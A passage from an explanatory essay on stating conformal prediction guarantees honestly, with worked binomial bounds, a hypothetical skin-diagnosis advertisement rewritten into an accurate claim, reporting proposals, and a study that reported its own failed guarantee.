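| (no condition) | where at least one of ten sampled answers is correct | The proof assumes this, but users will ask other questions too |
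| "medical scenarios" | medical exams | No patients or doctors took part |
| "practical" applications | random splits of four datasets | Shuffling makes questions exchangeable, which real use does not |

The rewritten claim still lacks the share of questions for which none of the ten answers was correct. Readers need this share to work out coverage for all questions, and the authors could get it by counting.

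The second claim is an invented advertisement. Suppose a company sells software that lists possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin lesion, and its website says "guaranteed 95% safe". The company calibrated the software to a 95% target at two teaching hospitals. A clinic then checked it on 300 new patients who had biopsies, and the list included the biopsy diagnosis for 285 of them. For that clinic, an accurate claim would be:

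> For patients at this clinic who have a skin lesion biopsied, the software's list includes the biopsy diagnosis at least 92.4% of the time in the long run (95% confidence). This figure comes from a check of 300 such patients seen between March and May 2026, in which the list included the diagnosis for 285. It applies only if later patients, cameras and software settings are like those in the check.

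The revised claim omits "safe" because nobody measured harm. To use the word, the company would have to say which actions count as harmful and measure how often they happen.

The revised claim uses 92.4% instead of 95% because a target is only a setting in the software. The clinic did observe exactly 95%, but 300 patients are too few to rule out a somewhat lower long-run rate. The revised claim also replaces "guaranteed" with a confidence level and a list of conditions.

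The word "biopsied" is new because the check provides no evidence about lesions that doctors looked at and left alone.

### Four kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method has at least 90% coverage on average if cases are exchangeable | A proof, and a procedure that follows its conditions |
| The software carries out the method correctly on this dataset | Average coverage over random splits that matches the theoretical value |
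| This calibrated system has at least 90% coverage, with 90% confidence | Enough independent calibration cases, and a threshold chosen for that confidence |
| This system has at least 90% coverage at this hospital, with 95% confidence | New labelled cases from the hospital, which nobody used to build, calibrate or choose the system |

Each row comes closer to what a hospital needs to know. The first three depend on future cases being like the calibration cases. The last comes from testing the system on the hospital's own patients, so it depends instead on later patients being like those tested.

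Most papers that claim "guaranteed" coverage have evidence for the first two rows. Often, the only drawback of moving to the third row is slightly larger prediction sets.

### Stating confidence in one calibrated system

A guarantee for a system with a fixed threshold has this form:

P(the system's long-run coverage is at least 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ

The parameter δ is the maximum accepted probability that a randomly drawn calibration set produces a system with coverage below 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of calibrations produce a system with at least 90% coverage.

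The usual threshold doesn't achieve this, because coverage varies around its average from one calibration to the next. The remedy is to take a higher score as the threshold. Suppose there are n calibration scores and the threshold is the k-th smallest. Coverage is below 90% if the threshold is below the 90th percentile of the population's scores. This happens when at most n − k of the calibration scores come from the population's highest tenth. If cases are independent and scores don't tie, then

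P(coverage is below 90%) = P(Binomial(n, 0.1) ≤ n − k)

With 100 calibration cases, the usual threshold is the 91st-lowest score. The system falls below target if at most nine of the 100 scores come from the highest tenth of the score distribution, which has a 45% chance of happening. Using the 94th score reduces the chance of falling below target to 11.7%, which is still above δ = 0.1. The 95th reduces it to 5.8%, so it is the lowest score that meets the requirement.

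| Calibration cases | Usual position | Chance of coverage below 90% | Position for 90% confidence | Average coverage at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21st | 34% | 22nd | 95.7% |
| 100 | 91st | 45% | 95th | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 48% | 913th | 91.2% |

This guarantee requires at least 22 cases, compared with nine for the ordinary one. With 21 cases, even using the highest score as the threshold leaves a 10.9% chance (0.9^21) of falling short of the target. With more cases, the system doesn't have to aim as far above the target to meet the guarantee.

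Petrus Zwart proposes this kind of correction in *Conformal Tradeoffs*. In his simulations with 100 calibration cases, coverage over the next 100 cases fell below 90% in 40.8% of runs with the usual threshold and 9.6% with the corrected one. In twelve yes-or-no tests of whether chemicals are toxic, the correction raised the average set size from 1.41 to 1.54 labels, while a cruder method with the same aim raised it to 1.78.

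If a system is already in use, its operators can keep the threshold and make a weaker claim. For example, a hospital that used 100 calibration cases and the ordinary 90% threshold can state with 90% confidence that coverage is at least 86%, according to a formula that Kladny and colleagues quote from Vovk. With 1,000 cases, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 1,000 as a rough guideline. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts the probability of coverage in that range at about 96%.

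The same problem arises in engineering. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) want error ranges for each region of an aircraft, but some regions have little data. They argue that the average guarantee loses its relevance in those regions, and they provide free software for a guarantee about the single system an engineer has built. A hospital that calibrates separately for a rare disease faces much the same problem.

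### Testing 300 new cases where the system will run

If new cases are independent and the system is fixed, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The clinic in the skin example had 15 misses in 300 cases. The Clopper-Pearson exact method finds the miss rate at which 15 or fewer misses would have a 5% probability. That rate is 7.6%, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 92.4%.

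The clinic could have claimed at least 90% coverage with the same confidence if it had no more than 21 misses, and at least 95% if it had no more than eight. A system whose true coverage is exactly 95% would have eight or fewer misses less than 4% of the time, so a company that wants to advertise 95% needs a system with higher true coverage.

The bound is valid only if the clinic chose the system and the measure before looking at the results. The patients should also be consecutive or randomly chosen, because a doctor who picks "suitable" cases may leave out the difficult ones.

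A check of this size gives little information about rare diseases. If 15 of the 300 patients had melanoma and all their lists included it, the clinic could claim only that coverage for melanoma is at least 82%, because with 82% coverage there would still be about a 5% chance (0.82^15) of all 15 lists including it.

The same cases can also show how useful the sets are. In Zwart's separate test data for one of the toxicity tests, 76.8% of chemicals got a single label and 23.2% got both. Wrong single labels made up 8.1% of all chemicals, so about one in ten of the single labels was wrong. A buyer would learn more from these figures than from coverage alone, and calculating them requires no extra labelling.

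The 92.4% remains informative for as long as the patients, equipment, diagnostic practice and software stay much the same, and nobody can calculate how long that will be. A new model version makes the figure out of date immediately, because the 300 cases reflect the old version. Slower changes are harder to notice, so the clinic needs to repeat the check.

Suppose the clinic labels another 300 patients and opens an investigation if it finds 22 or more misses. If coverage is still 95%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. The chance of detecting a drop is about 95% if coverage has fallen to 90%, but less than half if it has fallen to 93%. At 100 biopsies a month, each check takes three months, and a fall from 95% to 90% would cause about 15 additional misses in that time. The claim should therefore include the date of the last check.

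### What critics ask authors to disclose

Kladny and colleagues point out that clinicians and regulators can misread a valid guarantee if nobody explains what it means in practice. They call for "communication standards and reporting practices" that spell out what people can and cannot expect from a system in use. They don't draft such a standard, but some of its contents follow from their argument. A report would give the number of calibration cases, how often the hospital will recalibrate, and a bound on the coverage of the particular system the hospital will use. Without these, a reader may take "valid for any sample size" to mean that ten cases are enough.

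Doula and Mühlhäuser make a more specific proposal for language models, with three steps:

1. State what the guarantee assumes about the system's settings. They may be fixed, vary in stable proportions, or be unknown when a question arrives.
2. Report how coverage changes when the settings used for calibration differ from those in use, for every setting that might change.
3. If the settings aren't known in advance, also report results for a method designed for that situation, such as using the largest threshold from all the possible settings.

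The second step should include the worst result as well as the average. In one of their experiments, they fixed the numerical precision in use and averaged over the temperatures in use. When the models sorted texts into 14 topics, coverage with the worst mismatched calibration was 89% for one model but 22% for another, against a 90% target. An average over models would hide that difference.

These steps need more computing time but no new mathematics. A company that rents a model from another provider may be unable to find out the model's precision, and should then treat that setting as unknown.

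Some authors already disclose unfavourable results prominently. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to text classification, does so in three sentences. It opens its results by reporting "substantial undercoverage on hard or minority classes". It adds that no method reached its target when exchangeability failed, and that calibrating each class separately reduced the problem but did not remove it. It therefore reports results by class and advises using other safeguards as well.

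### A study that reported its own failed guarantee

An author can also decide what would count as failure before seeing the results. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) did this in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* for a tool that ranks relation-extraction systems, which read documents and list facts such as who was born where. The rankings of these systems can reverse when researchers switch to a corrected answer key. For each pair of systems, the tool either picks the better one or reports a tie.

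The researchers wanted at most 10% of the tool's rankings to be wrong. They calibrated it on one version of the answer key, using a method related to conformal prediction that gives a guarantee with 90% confidence. They tested it on another version, then swapped the two and repeated the test. Before the main run, they set three pass criteria and wrote down how they would describe each outcome. They would call the tool "a guaranteed, adjustable evaluation reader" only if it met all three criteria.

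| Run | Allowed error rate | Wrong rankings in the two tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 10% | 2 of 9 (22.2%) and 6 of 14 (42.9%) | Failed |
| With an added check | 10% | 1 of 8 (12.5%) and 0 of 7 | Failed |
| With an added check | 20% | 1 of 10 (10%) and 0 of 9 | Passed |

The original tool also missed a second criterion, because it declared too few ties on disputed pairs. Lu and colleagues reported the failure as they had said they would. The tool had assigned full confidence to its wrong rankings, so no confidence threshold could have removed them. The test also used pairs on which the answer keys disagree, where exchangeability between the keys is least plausible.

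The added check allowed a ranking only if it agreed with the answer key used for calibration. The researchers disclose that they relaxed the limit to 20% after the first failure and that they corrected a coding error before the final results. A trivial method that copied the answer key also met the 20% limit, so meeting it was not difficult.

The test was too small, even though its criteria were fixed in advance. As with the 22 calibration cases for a 90% target, a 10% error limit needs at least 22 pairs with no errors. The calibration part had at most 20 pairs, so it couldn't have supported the guarantee even if none of them had contained an error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have worked this out before the first run.

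Because the samples are small, the two failures also differ in strength as evidence. A tool with a true error rate of 10% would make at least one error in eight rankings 57% of the time, so the 12.5% result is very weak evidence that the true rate is above 10%. At the same true rate, six or more errors in 14 would occur in only about one in 700 tests if the pairs were independent. The pairs aren't fully independent, because different pairs can share a system, but the original tool's failure is still hard to attribute to chance.

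The study was not about medicine, and nobody outside the team timestamped the criteria. A hospital could still use the same procedure. Before labeling any cases, it would write down the allowed miss rate, the number of patients and the wording it would use to report a failed result.

### Two objections to fuller statements

One objection is that full statements are too long for an abstract. The rewritten ConU claim is certainly longer than the original, but much of the detail can go in the methods section. In the abstract, two sentences would do:

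> If the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, then on average at least 90% of prediction sets contain an answer that an automated judge accepts, among questions where the judge accepts at least one of ten sampled answers. Coverage was 90% to 100% across seven language models on random splits of four datasets, two of them medical exams.

This version has 43 words, five fewer than the two sentences it replaces. It leaves out the judge's name and the similarity cut-off, but nothing in it is false.

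In a title or on a slide, "90% average coverage under exchangeability" is short and accurate. Readers who don't know those terms need a longer version, such as "right for 90% of patients on average, if new patients are like those used to set it up", with "right" explained nearby. For the skin software, the company could write "The list included the biopsy diagnosis for 285 of 300 patients at one clinic in 2026", which a doctor can understand without knowing what conformal prediction is.

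The other objection is that caution could backfire. If one company lists its assumptions and a competitor advertises "99% accurate AI" with no guarantee, a hospital may buy the competitor's product. This worry is reasonable, and honest wording by one company won't solve it.

But the competitor's 99% has the same gaps. Somebody decided which answers were correct and which cases to include, and the figure may not hold at another hospital. A buyer who asks both companies for the same five parts will see that only one company also has a theorem. The buyer can also test both products on the same 300 patients, since the binomial bound works for any fixed system.

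Supporters of conformal prediction can acknowledge its limits and still recommend it. Bellotti and Zhao, who recommend it for trustworthy AI, include a table of AI risks and how the method reduces them. They leave blank the entries for biased predictions, misaligned objectives, and security and privacy.

Overstating a guarantee can also drive users away. Kladny and colleagues warn that if people misplace their trust in guarantees and then see repeated failures, clinicians and the public could lose confidence in medical AI. A hospital that is told a method is "95% safe" and then finds 15 missed diagnoses in 300 patients may conclude that the method is broken, even though that is the 5% error rate a 95% target allows.
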